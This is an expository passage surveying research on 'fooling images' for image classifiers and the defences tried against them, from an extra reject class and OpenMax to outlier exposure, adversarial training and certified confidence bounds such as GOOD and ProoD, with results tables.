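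### Fifteen networks for digits

Nguyen and colleagues first tried the extra class on MNIST. They put CPPN patterns that had fooled the original LeNet into an eleventh class and trained a second network on the ten digits plus this class. Then they ran the pattern search against the second network, added the new images to the eleventh class, and trained a third network, repeating the process until they had fifteen networks. The first batch had 6,000 images, to match the size of the digit classes, and each later batch had 1,000. Half of the images came from the last generation of a search and half from the first, so the class also contained patterns that the search had hardly begun to improve.

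| Network | Images in the extra class | Median confidence of new fooling images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.99% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 97.42% |
| 3 | 7,000 | 99.83% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 72.52% |
| 5 | 9,000 | 97.55% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 99.68% |
| 7 | 11,000 | 76.13% |
| 8 | 12,000 | 99.96% |
| 9 | 13,000 | 99.51% |
| 10 | 14,000 | 99.48% |
| 11 | 15,000 | 98.62% |
| 12 | 16,000 | 99.97% |
| 13 | 17,000 | 99.93% |
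| 14 | 18,000 | 99.15% |
| 15 | 19,000 | 99.15% |

The retrained networks learned to put the old fooling images into the extra class, and they classified digits about as well as before (0.95% errors for the last network, 0.94% for the first). But the search kept finding new fooling images. The median confidence in these images dropped to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but each time it was back above 97% for the next network, which had trained on the same images plus 1,000 more. If the extra class had caused the dips, the protection should have grown as the class did. More likely, the fourth and seventh networks just happened to be harder to fool, since the researchers trained only one network per round.

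### One round on photographs

On ImageNet, the extra class seemed to make the network harder to fool. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 patterns that had fooled AlexNet as class 1,001 and trained a new network on the enlarged set, which took about ten days on one graphics processor. The same pattern search then reached a median confidence of 11.7%, down from 88.1%. The new network's error on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%.

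On ImageNet, the extra class was roughly seven times as large as any other class, and without this imbalance retraining did not prevent fooling. On MNIST, enlarging the extra class did not help, even when it held about a quarter of all training images. The 9,000 fooling patterns used on ImageNet were less than 1% of the training set, so the amount of fooling data can't be the whole reason why the results differed.

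Nguyen and colleagues suspected that CPPN patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. A CPPN can nearly draw a digit, which is a few smooth strokes on a plain background, but its images lack the texture and clutter of photographs.

In a test on 70 PicBreeder pictures that people can recognise, the retrained network put 45 (64%) into the fooling class, though it had never seen pictures like these. It had evidently learned to recognise the CPPN style rather than the absence of an object. This explains why the new search did so badly, since every image it can propose is in that style.

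The drop to 11.7% is therefore evidence only about the pattern search, which had only about 2,000 queries per class. The researchers did not rerun the pixel search or the gradient search on the retrained network, and the gradient search had reached 99.99% on the original. They also did only one round of retraining on ImageNet, compared with fourteen on MNIST, where the second network's median was not the lowest.

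### Retraining only the last layer

Gupta and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment in 2025 with AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. They added 12,000 fooling images (10,000 for training and 2,000 for validation) as class 1,001. They trained only the final layer, for ten passes through the data, until accuracy on photographs had recovered. Then they ran all three searches again. The table gives median confidence.

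| Network | Search | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Patterns, 2014 settings | 90.81% | 83.97% |
| AlexNet | Static, extended | 99.91% | 99.72% |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | 96.85% | 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | Patterns, 2014 settings | 51.62% | 60.05% |
| ResNet-50 | Static, extended | 79.51% | 2.60% |
| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | 98.02% | 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | Patterns, 2014 settings | 79.48% | 75.42% |
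| ViT-B/16 | Static, extended | 99.49% | 99.95% |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 99.61% | 99.99% |

Only ResNet-50 became resistant, and only to static. Its mean for static was 16.06%, far above the median, so some classes were still easy to fool. ViT-B/16 stayed at almost 100% for static and SPOOF. The small changes for patterns probably mean little, since retraining seems to have made ResNet-50 about eight points easier to fool and AlexNet about seven points harder.

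The SPOOF rows are not a fair before-and-after comparison, because the search had 50,000 queries per class before retraining and 150,000 after. Gupta and colleagues raised the limit because confidence was still rising at 50,000. Retraining therefore slowed SPOOF down, but tripling the queries made up for it.

The first row is the closest match to the 2014 experiment. Both teams used AlexNet, the pattern search, about 2,000 queries per class and an extra class of 9,000 or 10,000 images. The median fell by 76 points in 2014 and by 7 in 2025. The main remaining difference is how much of the network each team retrained.

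The frozen layers turn each image into a list of features, and the final layer computes every logit as a weighted sum of them. If a pattern and a photograph of a baseball produce nearly the same features, no choice of final weights can give them very different logits for any class. The frozen layers learned their features from 1,000 kinds of photograph, a task that did not require detecting, say, unnaturally smooth curves. Full retraining can change the earlier layers until they detect such signs. The AlexNet of 2014 could therefore learn to recognise CPPN images in a way that the AlexNet of 2025 mostly could not.

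Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining offers "no meaningful resilience", which is true of the limited retraining they tried. Their experiment doesn't show what a full retraining of ViT-B/16 on static or SPOOF images would do. Judging by the MNIST rounds, finding out would take several rounds of retraining and more than one kind of search. In the one comparable attempt on a very large network, CLIP was retrained with an "off-manifold" token, and a new search then found new fooling images.

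### OpenMax

An extra class needs examples, and nobody can collect examples of everything. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, proposed a method that needs neither fooling images nor retraining. Their method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax step of a finished network with a version that can answer "unknown". For ImageNet it works like this:

1. For each class, take the training photographs that the network labels correctly and average their lists of 1,000 logits. The average shows what the network's response to that class usually looks like.
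2. Measure how far each of those photographs is from the average, and fit a curve to the 20 largest distances. The curve turns any distance into a probability that an image is an outlier for the class.
3. For a new image, take the ten classes with the highest logits and remove a share of each logit, which is larger the more the image looks like an outlier for that class. Add up what was removed, and use it as the logit of "unknown".
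4. Apply softmax to all 1,001 logits. Reject the image if "unknown" comes first, or if the highest confidence is below a cut-off.

Suppose an image has a logit of 20 for "baseball" and 0 for everything else, and its distance from the average baseball gives an outlier probability of 95%. For the top class, OpenMax multiplies this probability by 0.9 and moves that share of the logit, 85.5%, to "unknown". This gives "unknown" a logit of 17.1 and leaves 2.9 for "baseball", so "unknown" gets almost all the confidence. With an outlier probability of 10%, only 1.8 would move and the image would still be classified as a baseball.

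OpenMax uses the logits of the other classes as well as that of the predicted class. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for great white sharks and whales. Nothing in a search for fooling images favours reproducing this pattern, and lowering the competing logits even raises the target's softmax score. For OpenMax to accept an image, it needs a high logit for the target and roughly the usual logits for the other 999 classes. Bendale and Boult hoped that any image meeting these conditions would also look like the class to people.

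"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" tested OpenMax on AlexNet with 80,000 images: the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, 15,000 photographs from classes that ImageNet had dropped, and 15,000 of the fooling images from 2014. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best confidence cut-off, and 9,847 more than plain softmax. The paper did not use the fooling images to choose the cut-off, which makes the test fairer. But the 2014 searches had optimised those images against softmax, so the test does not show how well OpenMax rejects images designed to fool it.

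Bendale and Boult also proved that OpenMax accepts only a limited region around the training data. But the proof measures distance between lists of logits rather than between pictures, so it doesn't rule out an unrecognisable picture whose logits are close to the average for "goldfish".

### A search aimed at OpenMax

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, went looking for exactly such pictures. Boult had helped to design OpenMax. Their search, called LOTS, adjusts the pixels of an image x to reduce

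½ · |t − f(x)|²

where f(x) is the image's list of logits and t is a target list that the attacker chooses. They tried two targets for each class. One was artificial, with 100 for the chosen class and −100 for all the others. The other was the class average that OpenMax itself uses.

The search on GoogLeNet started from twelve images. Eight were photographs, two were patterns from 2014 and two were random noise. OpenMax had correctly classified all four unrecognisable images as "unknown". The table shows the share of ImageNet's classes that LOTS could then make the network assign to each of them.

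| Starting image | Softmax, artificial target | OpenMax, artificial target | OpenMax, class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 99.9% | 81.8% | 98.2% |
| Pattern 2 | 99.6% | 72.9% | 94.7% |
| Noise 1 | 99.9% | 79.3% | 95.6% |
| Noise 2 | 99.0% | 75.3% | 95.1% |

OpenMax made the artificial target less effective, but aiming at the class average instead removed nearly all of the benefit. The noise images were changed so little that they scored 0.999 out of 1 for similarity to the originals.

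The LOTS images weren't classified with high confidence, though. The search stopped as soon as the network gave the target label, and the two noise images were labelled "goldfish" with 15.6% and 17.3% confidence. This shows that OpenMax's "unknown" answer is easy to avoid, but not that OpenMax gives high confidence to noise. Continuing the search would probably raise the confidence, since an image closer to the class average loses less of its logit to "unknown", but Rozsa and colleagues didn't try it.

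### Training on unrelated photographs

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, went back to training with examples but used ordinary photographs instead of fooling images. Outlier exposure, as they call it, adds no class. It teaches the network to divide its confidence evenly whenever a picture belongs to none of its classes. For K classes, the loss on image data is

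average over training images of −log(confidence in the correct class) + 0.5 × average over outliers of −(1/K) · (sum over all classes of log(confidence in the class))

With ten classes, the loss term for one outlier, before it is multiplied by 0.5, is lowest (2.30) when the classifier gives every class 10%. It rises to 6.12 if one class gets 99% and the other nine share the rest equally. The loss now penalises confidence on images outside the classes, at least for the outliers in the training set.

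The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, for networks trained on small pictures, and from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes for the two networks trained on larger ones. The researchers removed any overlap with the test images, trained each network normally, and then trained it for ten more passes with outliers. In the table, a false alarm is a familiar picture that the network flags as unfamiliar when the cut-off is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

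| Trained to classify | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, with outliers | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

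The improvement carried over to kinds of image that were not among the outliers. The house-number network had seen only natural photographs as outliers, but it also became better at flagging emojis and random noise. For one kind of noise, its false-alarm rate fell from 5.4% to zero.

The choice of outliers matters a lot. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to the training pictures, the network memorised the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. This is close to what happened with CPPN patterns in 2014. Variety mattered more than quantity, and 50,000 of the 80 million images worked almost as well as the much larger set. Giving extra weight to the most difficult outliers helped the network detect difficult photographs but made it slightly worse at detecting noise.

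They also compared spreading confidence evenly across the classes with adding a separate "reject" class, and the reject class did worse. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) still argues for the reject class. These networks tend to give some class very high confidence on images far from the training data, and that class could be the harmless reject class, though the paper offers no guarantee that training will produce this. A reject class also requires someone to know and label the unfamiliar images in advance, which *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a test of both methods on photographs of plant diseases, calls a strong assumption.

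In recent work, Li and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection on most collections of unfamiliar photographs but not on MNIST digits, probably because the digits look so unlike photographs. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of the familiar classes taken under different conditions, because the network had learned to give low confidence to a wide range of images.

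The gains also shrink when the outliers and the familiar photographs come from the same source. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as the familiar ones and 800 others as outliers. A cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar photographs also accepted 69.17% of unfamiliar ones. The paper's own variant lowered this to 63.57%, but its AUROC was five points worse. Other researchers now make the outliers artificially. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) lists several such methods, including one that uses a diffusion model to generate realistic photographs of unlikely things.

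### Searching against outlier exposure

The main results for outlier exposure come from ready-made collections of images. In 2020, two teams instead tested it with a search. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) searched for the small change to each unfamiliar image that would raise the network's confidence most. For CIFAR-10 networks, no pixel value could change by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's results are given as AUROCs, where 50% is no better than guessing.

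| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Ordinary, after search | Outlier exposure | Outlier exposure, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 84.3% | 13.0% | 92.4% | 11.0% |
| House numbers | 87.7% | 10.6% | 97.6% | 3.7% |
| Classrooms | 88.9% | 13.6% | 98.9% | 20.0% |
| Random noise | 90.8% | 56.4% | 98.7% | 75.7% |

Outlier exposure gave excellent results on photographs before the search but almost no protection after it. On house numbers, it did worse than ordinary training. However, the images in these tests, like Fort's altered pictures, are still recognisable photographs.

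Outlier exposure did help in the noise row, which is the more relevant one here. The effect was larger on simpler data. For a digit network, with changes of up to 0.3 allowed, the AUROC for noise after the search was 36.5% with ordinary training and 100.0% with outlier exposure. For a house-number network, with changes of up to 0.03, it was 57.9% against 98.2%. Training on photographs therefore seems to lower confidence near random noise as well. But this search had to stay near the original noise, while a search for fooling images can set every pixel to any value. An unrestricted search would do at least as well, so these figures are an upper bound on the protection that outlier exposure gives.

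Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, allowed even smaller changes, of one step out of 255, but also altered the familiar photographs to make them look unfamiliar. For CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, the AUROC fell from 98.54% to 25.13%. For a network that classifies traffic signs, it fell only from 99.92% to 96.09%, so the damage depends heavily on the task. Worst-case training on both the familiar photographs and the outliers raised the CIFAR-10 figure after the attack to 91.26%.

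The later results agree. *RODEO* (2025) trained a detector on outliers generated to suit each dataset. It scored 93.1% on CIFAR-10, but 0.0% after a search with 1,000 steps. With worst-case training, it scored 87.4% before the search and 70.2% after. A detector given the same worst-case training with plain noise as the outliers scored only 64.4% even without a search, so the type of outlier still mattered.

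## Constraining the classifier itself

Constraining a classifier limits how strongly its answer can depend on the input. Researchers have tried constraints ranging from weight decay, which keeps the weights small, to training methods that mathematically guarantee an upper limit on confidence. The stronger constraints lower confidence on static, and with some of the resulting networks, a search for a high-confidence image produces a recognisable animal. But these constraints work close to the training images, and a search for fooling images can go much further away.

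### Constraining the image instead

In the 2014 paper, "regularisation" also means a penalty on the image during a search. Nguyen and colleagues had followed AlexNet's gradient to find unrecognisable images that it classified with more than 99.99% confidence. They then ran the search again and, after every step, multiplied the image's difference from the average ImageNet photograph by 0.99. If the gradient adds the same amount to a pixel at each step, this shrinking makes the pixel's difference from the average level off at about 100 times that amount instead of growing indefinitely. Pixels that matter little to the target class therefore stay close to the average. The new images were more recognisable, and AlexNet's mean confidence in them was 98.59%.

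Two other versions also blurred the image slightly after each step and reset the faintest fifth of its pixels. With smaller steps and a little more blur, many classes never reached 99% confidence, although some of the pictures were clearer.

The penalty steers the search away from static but doesn't change AlexNet, which still gives the earlier static images more than 99.99% confidence. Someone who wants to fool AlexNet has no reason to use the penalty. The clearer pictures show, however, that AlexNet responds to some real features of its classes as well as to meaningless ones.

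### Weight decay

Weight decay, the mildest constraint on the classifier itself, pulls every weight towards zero at each training step. With the common setting of 0.0005 and a step size of 0.01, each step shrinks a weight by five millionths of its value unless the gradient of the loss offsets this.

Nguyen and colleagues used this setting for their digit networks and for the ImageNet network they retrained with an extra class. Hein and colleagues used it for all their networks to give their new methods a strong baseline. The setting didn't prevent fooling in either case. The digit networks classified evolved patterns with a median confidence of 99.99%, and a search near noise images raised average confidence to 100.0% in all four of Hein's ordinary networks.

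Neither team varied the weight decay, so their results don't show whether networks without it would be even easier to fool. Much stronger weight decay might lower the confidence in fooling images, but it would also lower the confidence in real photographs, as halving the weights did in the four-pixel classifier.

### Low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues added a term to the loss that directly penalises confidence on noise. They call the simpler version CEDA, for confidence enhancing data augmentation. Its loss is

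average over training images of −log(confidence in the correct class) + λ × average over noise images of log(highest confidence in any class)

The researchers set λ to 1 and filled half of every training batch with noise images. Half of these were random pixels, and the other half were training images with their pixels shuffled. The researchers blurred them all and stretched them to full contrast. With ten classes, a noise image adds −0.01 to the second average if one class gets 99% confidence, and −2.30 if every class gets 10%, so training pushes the network towards equal confidences on noise. Outlier exposure works similarly but uses photographs, whereas this method doesn't require collecting extra images.

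The second version, ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training), applies worst-case training to the noise. Its loss is

average over training images of −log(confidence in the correct class) + λ × average over noise images z of the maximum, over all images u within 0.3 of z, of log(highest confidence in any class at u)

"Within 0.3" means that no pixel value in u differs from the corresponding value in z by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training approximates the maximum with 40 gradient steps of 0.0075, just enough to move a pixel value by 0.3. The researchers made the search five times longer for the test.

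| Trained on | Measure | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Test error | 0.51% | 0.74% | 0.66% |
| MNIST | Confidence on noise | 46.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| MNIST | Confidence after search | 100.0% | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| House numbers | Test error | 3.53% | 3.50% | 3.52% |
| House numbers | Confidence on noise | 72.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| House numbers | Confidence after search | 100.0% | 94.6% | 10.1% |
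| CIFAR-10 | Test error | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence on noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence after search | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Test error | 31.97% | 32.74% | 32.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | Confidence on noise | 61.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Confidence after search | 100.0% | 98.5% | 1.3% |

CEDA lowered the confidence on noise to the minimum that softmax allows, but on three of the four datasets, searching near the noise still raised it to about 95% or more. The extra class had the same weakness, since networks learned to recognize the fooling images they had seen but could still be fooled by new ones. ACET kept the confidence low even after the search, with almost no loss of accuracy.

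The benefit of ACET carried over to some unfamiliar pictures but not others. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence fell from 80.0% to 26.3% on house numbers but stayed at 76.4% on photographs from CIFAR-100.

Another test in the same paper went beyond the distance of 0.3. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by larger and larger factors until the network reached 99.9% confidence, then set every value above 1 to 1 to make the result a valid image again. The ordinary networks were more than 95% confident in about 99% or more of these images. With ACET the share was zero for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but 50.2% for the house-number network, even though ACET had lowered that network's confidence near noise. The house-number network typically needed a factor of about 50, and multiplying uniform noise by 50 turns all but about 2% of the values fully bright. Its images were therefore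 almost white with scattered darker dots, much like those SPOOK found for DINOv3.

The search results for ACET may also overstate its robustness. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that a network trained to give the same answer everywhere around a noise image can have a gradient of exactly zero there. A gradient search then stays where it started, even if a high-confidence image is nearby.

Results for ACET have varied a lot since. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 with photographs as the unfamiliar images and measured AUROCs between 74.5% and 98.9% after a search that could change each pixel value by up to 0.01. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, retrained it with a different network and different photographs, and tested it with several searches, including one that needs no gradient.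 With the same limit on pixel changes, the searches lowered the AUROC on smoothed noise from 99.9% to 40.2%, and on three sets of photographs they brought it below 5%. Meinke and colleagues found that the training is inconsistent and sometimes gives almost no protection.

### Worst-case training on photographs

Most research on worst-case training, usually under the name adversarial training, starts from labelled photographs instead of noise. The aim is to resist adversarial examples. The loss is

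average over training images x of the maximum, over all small changes δ, of −log(confidence in the correct class at x + δ)

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on altered photographs. For each training photograph, seven gradient steps searched for the most damaging change within a set limit, and the network then trained on the result. The limit was a Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel values) of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. Spread evenly over all the pixel values, either limit comes to less than 0.01 per value.

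Santurkar and colleagues then used the trained classifiers to make pictures. For each class, they fitted a normal distribution to the training photographs, drew a random sample from it (a blurry patch of typical colours) and followed the gradient towards the class. An ordinary network would turn this patch into noise that means nothing to people, but the networks with worst-case training turned it into dogs, birds and insects. Many of the randomly chosen samples they published look like distorted photographs.

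Suppose, for example, that photographs of cats always contain pointed ears and a faint texture that people can't see, and that photographs of dogs contain neither. Adding the ears to a picture changes it by a distance of 10, and adding the texture changes it by 0.2. An ordinary network can use either feature, and a search will choose the texture because it requires a smaller change. In worst-case training with a limit of 0.5, the most damaging change can remove the texture from every cat and add it to every dog, so a network that relies on the texture gets a high loss. A change within that limit can add or remove only a twentieth of the ears. After training, adding ears is therefore the main way to raise the confidence in "cat", so following the gradient has to add them to the picture.

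Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a more general explanation. They prove that gradients look meaningful when a network responds less to changes that lead away from the set of natural images than to changes within it. They find this property in networks trained with worst-case training, a penalty on the size of the gradient, or random noise added to the input. They also describe networks that are excessively robust, so a stronger constraint isn't always better.

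Constraining the classifier also lowers its accuracy. The ImageNet network used to make these pictures classified only 45% of photographs correctly, compared with about 76% for the older of PyTorch's two ordinary versions of ResNet-50.

The pictures are weaker evidence against fooling than they look, mainly because each search began from a blurry image that already had the typical colours and layout of its class. On ImageNet the search took 60 steps of length 1 and could move at most a distance of 40 from its starting image, or about 0.10 per pixel value if spread evenly, so it stayed among images that somewhat resemble the class. A search for fooling images starts from noise or a blank canvas and has no such limit.

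The usual measures of picture quality also gave conflicting results. The Inception Score, which is higher when a second classifier labels pictures confidently, was 259 for these pictures and 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. But the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of pictures is from real photographs, was much worse (36.0 against 7.4). Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too. A high score from a second classifier therefore doesn't prove that a picture is recognizable.

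### Static after worst-case training

Worst-case training on photographs still leaves the loss without any term for images far from them. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, tested what this means for static. They also combined worst-case training on labelled photographs with worst-case training on unfamiliar ones, in a method they call RATIO. Its loss is

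average over training images of the worst −log(confidence in the correct class) nearby + λ × average over unfamiliar images of the worst departure from equal confidences nearby

The unfamiliar images used in training came from 80 Million Tiny Images, so no network in the table below had trained on random noise. One search could change each CIFAR-10 test photograph by a distance of up to 0.5. A separate search could change each noise image by a distance of up to 1, or about 0.02 per pixel value. The last two columns give the AUROC for using the network's confidence to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from noise.

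| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Noise AUROC | Noise AUROC after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 95.0% | 9.4% |
| Worst-case on photographs, ready-made network | 90.8% | 69.3% | 46.1% | 20.7% |
| Worst-case on photographs, own network | 90.8% | 70.4% | 83.2% | 62.0% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| RATIO | 91.1% | 73.3% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| RATIO, smaller changes to photographs | 93.5% | 70.5% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

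The network in the second row resists small attacks on photographs about as well as the others, but more than half the time it is more confident on plain static than on a genuine photograph, even before any search for fooling examples. The ordinary network does much better on plain static. Augustin and colleagues trained their own version of the second-row network with stronger data augmentation, which helped, but its AUROC was still below the ordinary network's until the search began.

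The networks that had also trained on the worst input near unfamiliar photographs kept almost perfect scores on noise but did less well near unfamiliar photographs. The version of RATIO trained with the smaller changes to photographs had an AUROC of 73.0% on CIFAR-100 pictures after the search.

In a longer search, Augustin and colleagues altered unfamiliar pictures, by distances of up to 3, to raise a network's confidence in whichever class it already favoured. Features of that class appeared both with RATIO and with ordinary worst-case training, which used only photographs. But the network with ordinary worst-case training was often very confident before any strong feature was visible, whereas RATIO's confidence mostly rose along with the features. To compare the networks fairly, the researchers had first rescaled each one's logits so that its confidence matched its accuracy on real photographs.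 Otherwise RATIO would have looked too cautious, because half of its training images belonged to no class.

*Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey, warns that adding unfamiliar images to worst-case training may further reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. The effect was small in the RATIO results. With photographs changed by up to 0.5, accuracy rose from 90.8% to 91.1% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 70.6% to 69.2% on CIFAR-100. Most of the loss on CIFAR-100 comes from worst-case training itself, since an ordinary network reached 81.5%.

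### Searches without a photograph to start from

The clearest negative result comes from a network that Aleksander Madry's group trained on MNIST digits to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. It still labelled 88.79% of digits correctly under the strongest attack known in 2018, but Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, found it straightforward to make unrecognisable images that it classified as digits with high certainty.

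They also found that the network's protection depended on how one measures a change. If an attack could change a few pixels by a lot, instead of all pixels by a little, the network was as easy to fool as one without a defence. SPOOF makes this kind of change, setting a small share of the pixels on a black canvas to any value.

Part of the resistance to small changes came from MNIST's pixels, most of which are nearly black or nearly white, rather than from better recognition of digits. Rounding each pixel value to the nearer of 0 and 1 undoes any change of 0.3 to a fully black or fully white pixel. Schott and colleagues found that rounding the input gave an ordinary network almost the same protection as worst-case training.

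For photographs, the closest test is Salvatore and colleagues' search from random noise, which produced a few recognisable animals on the most resistant networks. This is better than the digit result and shows that worst-case training can change what such a search finds. But most classes did not give recognisable pictures, and the search followed gradients, which changes many pixels a little at a time. Gupta and colleagues did not run SPOOF or SPOOK on a network with worst-case training. A black canvas with a few bright dots would test such a network on large changes to a few pixels, which its training leaves out.

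### Data and compute

Worst-case training takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because it adds seven search steps that each take about as much as an ordinary training step. RATIO adds a search of 20 to 40 steps for every unfamiliar image, which brings the total to roughly 30 to 50 times that of ordinary training on the same photographs. Augustin and colleagues shortened this search to ten steps for larger pictures. Meinke and colleagues later judged that full ACET training at ImageNet's resolution would take an infeasible amount of computation.

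Training can also fail without any obvious sign when it has too little compute. When the search in ACET had only 20 steps, it often missed the worst input, and the network gradually lost its protection while the loss looked fine. Augustin and colleagues raised the number of steps to 40, but ResNet-50 still failed on CIFAR-10, so they had to use the smaller ResNet-18. Even ResNet-18 failed on CIFAR-100. The larger network was therefore harder to constrain in this way. Adding worst-case training on labelled photographs, as in RATIO, made the training stable again.

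More images seem to help. Networks with worst-case training overfit, so their accuracy under attack falls late in training, and Augustin and colleagues had to keep an earlier version of the network. With RATIO, accuracy under attack was highest at the end of training. RATIO raised it from 70.4% to 73.3% at a distance of 0.5, and from 38.2% to 44.1% at a distance of 1. They think this is partly because the network had seen more images, even though the extra ones belonged to none of its classes.

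However, RATIO changes the loss as well as the number of images, so the improvement may not come from the extra images alone. The same doubt applies to Salvatore and colleagues' comparison, in which some of the most resistant networks had trained on generated images. Even with RATIO's extra images, changes of distance 1 could make the classifier mislabel more than half of the test photographs.

### A ceiling on confidence

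All these results depend on searches for fooling examples, and a better search may find what an earlier one missed. Bitterwolf and colleagues instead calculated an upper limit on the classifier's confidence for all images near a given one. Their training method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), lowers that limit.

The calculation follows a range of values through the network, layer by layer. Take a unit that computes 2a − 3b, where a and b are pixel values of 0.5 that can each move by 0.01. Its highest possible value is 2 × 0.51 − 3 × 0.49 = −0.45, and its lowest is 2 × 0.49 − 3 × 0.51 = −0.55. The next layer takes these ranges as its input, and so on up to the logits. The last step turns the largest possible differences between logits into a ceiling on the confidence. If no logit can exceed any other by more than 0.5, then with ten classes no confidence can exceed

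1 / (1 + 9 × exp(−0.5)) = 15.5%

The ceiling is always correct, but it can be far too high. If two units both copy pixel a, each has the range 0.49 to 0.51. A later unit that subtracts one from the other always outputs 0, but the calculation gives it a range of −0.02 to 0.02 because it treats the two units as if they varied independently. These errors grow with every layer, so the method works best on fairly shallow networks trained to keep the ranges narrow.

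A CIFAR-10 network trained with GOOD has a confidence ceiling of 22.7% over all images that differ from one picture of a chimpanzee by at most 0.01 in any pixel value. The table below uses such ceilings for whole collections of images. The guaranteed AUROC is what the AUROC would be if the network's confidence on every unfamiliar image equaled that image's ceiling.

| Trained on | Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, GOOD | Guaranteed AUROC, noise | Guaranteed AUROC, photographs |
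|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.4% (CIFAR-10 in grey) |
| House numbers | 0.03 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 99.8% | 97.3% (CIFAR-100) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 90.1% | 99.0% | 54.2% (CIFAR-100) |

For noise, these are the strongest results of any remedy so far. No search can find an image that the network classifies confidently within these distances of most of the tested noise images. The guarantee is much weaker when the unfamiliar images resemble the training images. On handwritten letters, the MNIST network's guaranteed AUROC was only 3.3%, although its average confidence on unaltered letters was 27.1%, compared with 91.5% for an ordinary network.

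The CIFAR-10 network's AUROC on CIFAR-100 pictures before any search was also lower, at 70.0% against 84.3% with ordinary training. Some of the unfamiliar training photographs still showed CIFAR-10 classes, and the network could keep the ceiling low for those only by losing confidence in genuine CIFAR-10 pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied the ceiling only to the easiest 80% of unfamiliar images in each batch. This raised the AUROC before a search to 85.6% but lowered the guaranteed AUROC to 42.3%.

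The accuracies in the last row are equal, but both networks had the shallow design that the calculation needs, and deeper networks are more accurate. When Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD, it reached 87.39% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.01% for an ordinary ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100 it never got above 25%.

### Keeping the accuracy

Meinke and colleagues avoided most of this loss by splitting the work between two networks. In their method, ProoD, a small network estimates the probability q that an image belongs to the familiar kind, and a separate classifier of any design gives its usual confidences. For K classes, the final confidence in class y is

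q × (classifier's confidence in y) + (1 − q) / K

A ceiling on q is enough to limit the final confidence because the classifier's own confidence can't exceed 100%, so only the small network has to be shallow. If q can't exceed 5% near some image and there are ten classes, the final confidence there can't exceed 0.05 + 0.95 / 10 = 14.5%, even if the classifier is completely sure.

The small network tends to underestimate the odds that an image is familiar, because its training treats familiar and unfamiliar images as equally common. Meinke and colleagues corrected for this by adding a constant to its output (3 for CIFAR-10), which multiplies those odds by about 20. But this also weakens the limits on confidence. A ceiling of 5% on q becomes 51%, and the ceiling on the final confidence rises from 14.5% to 56%.

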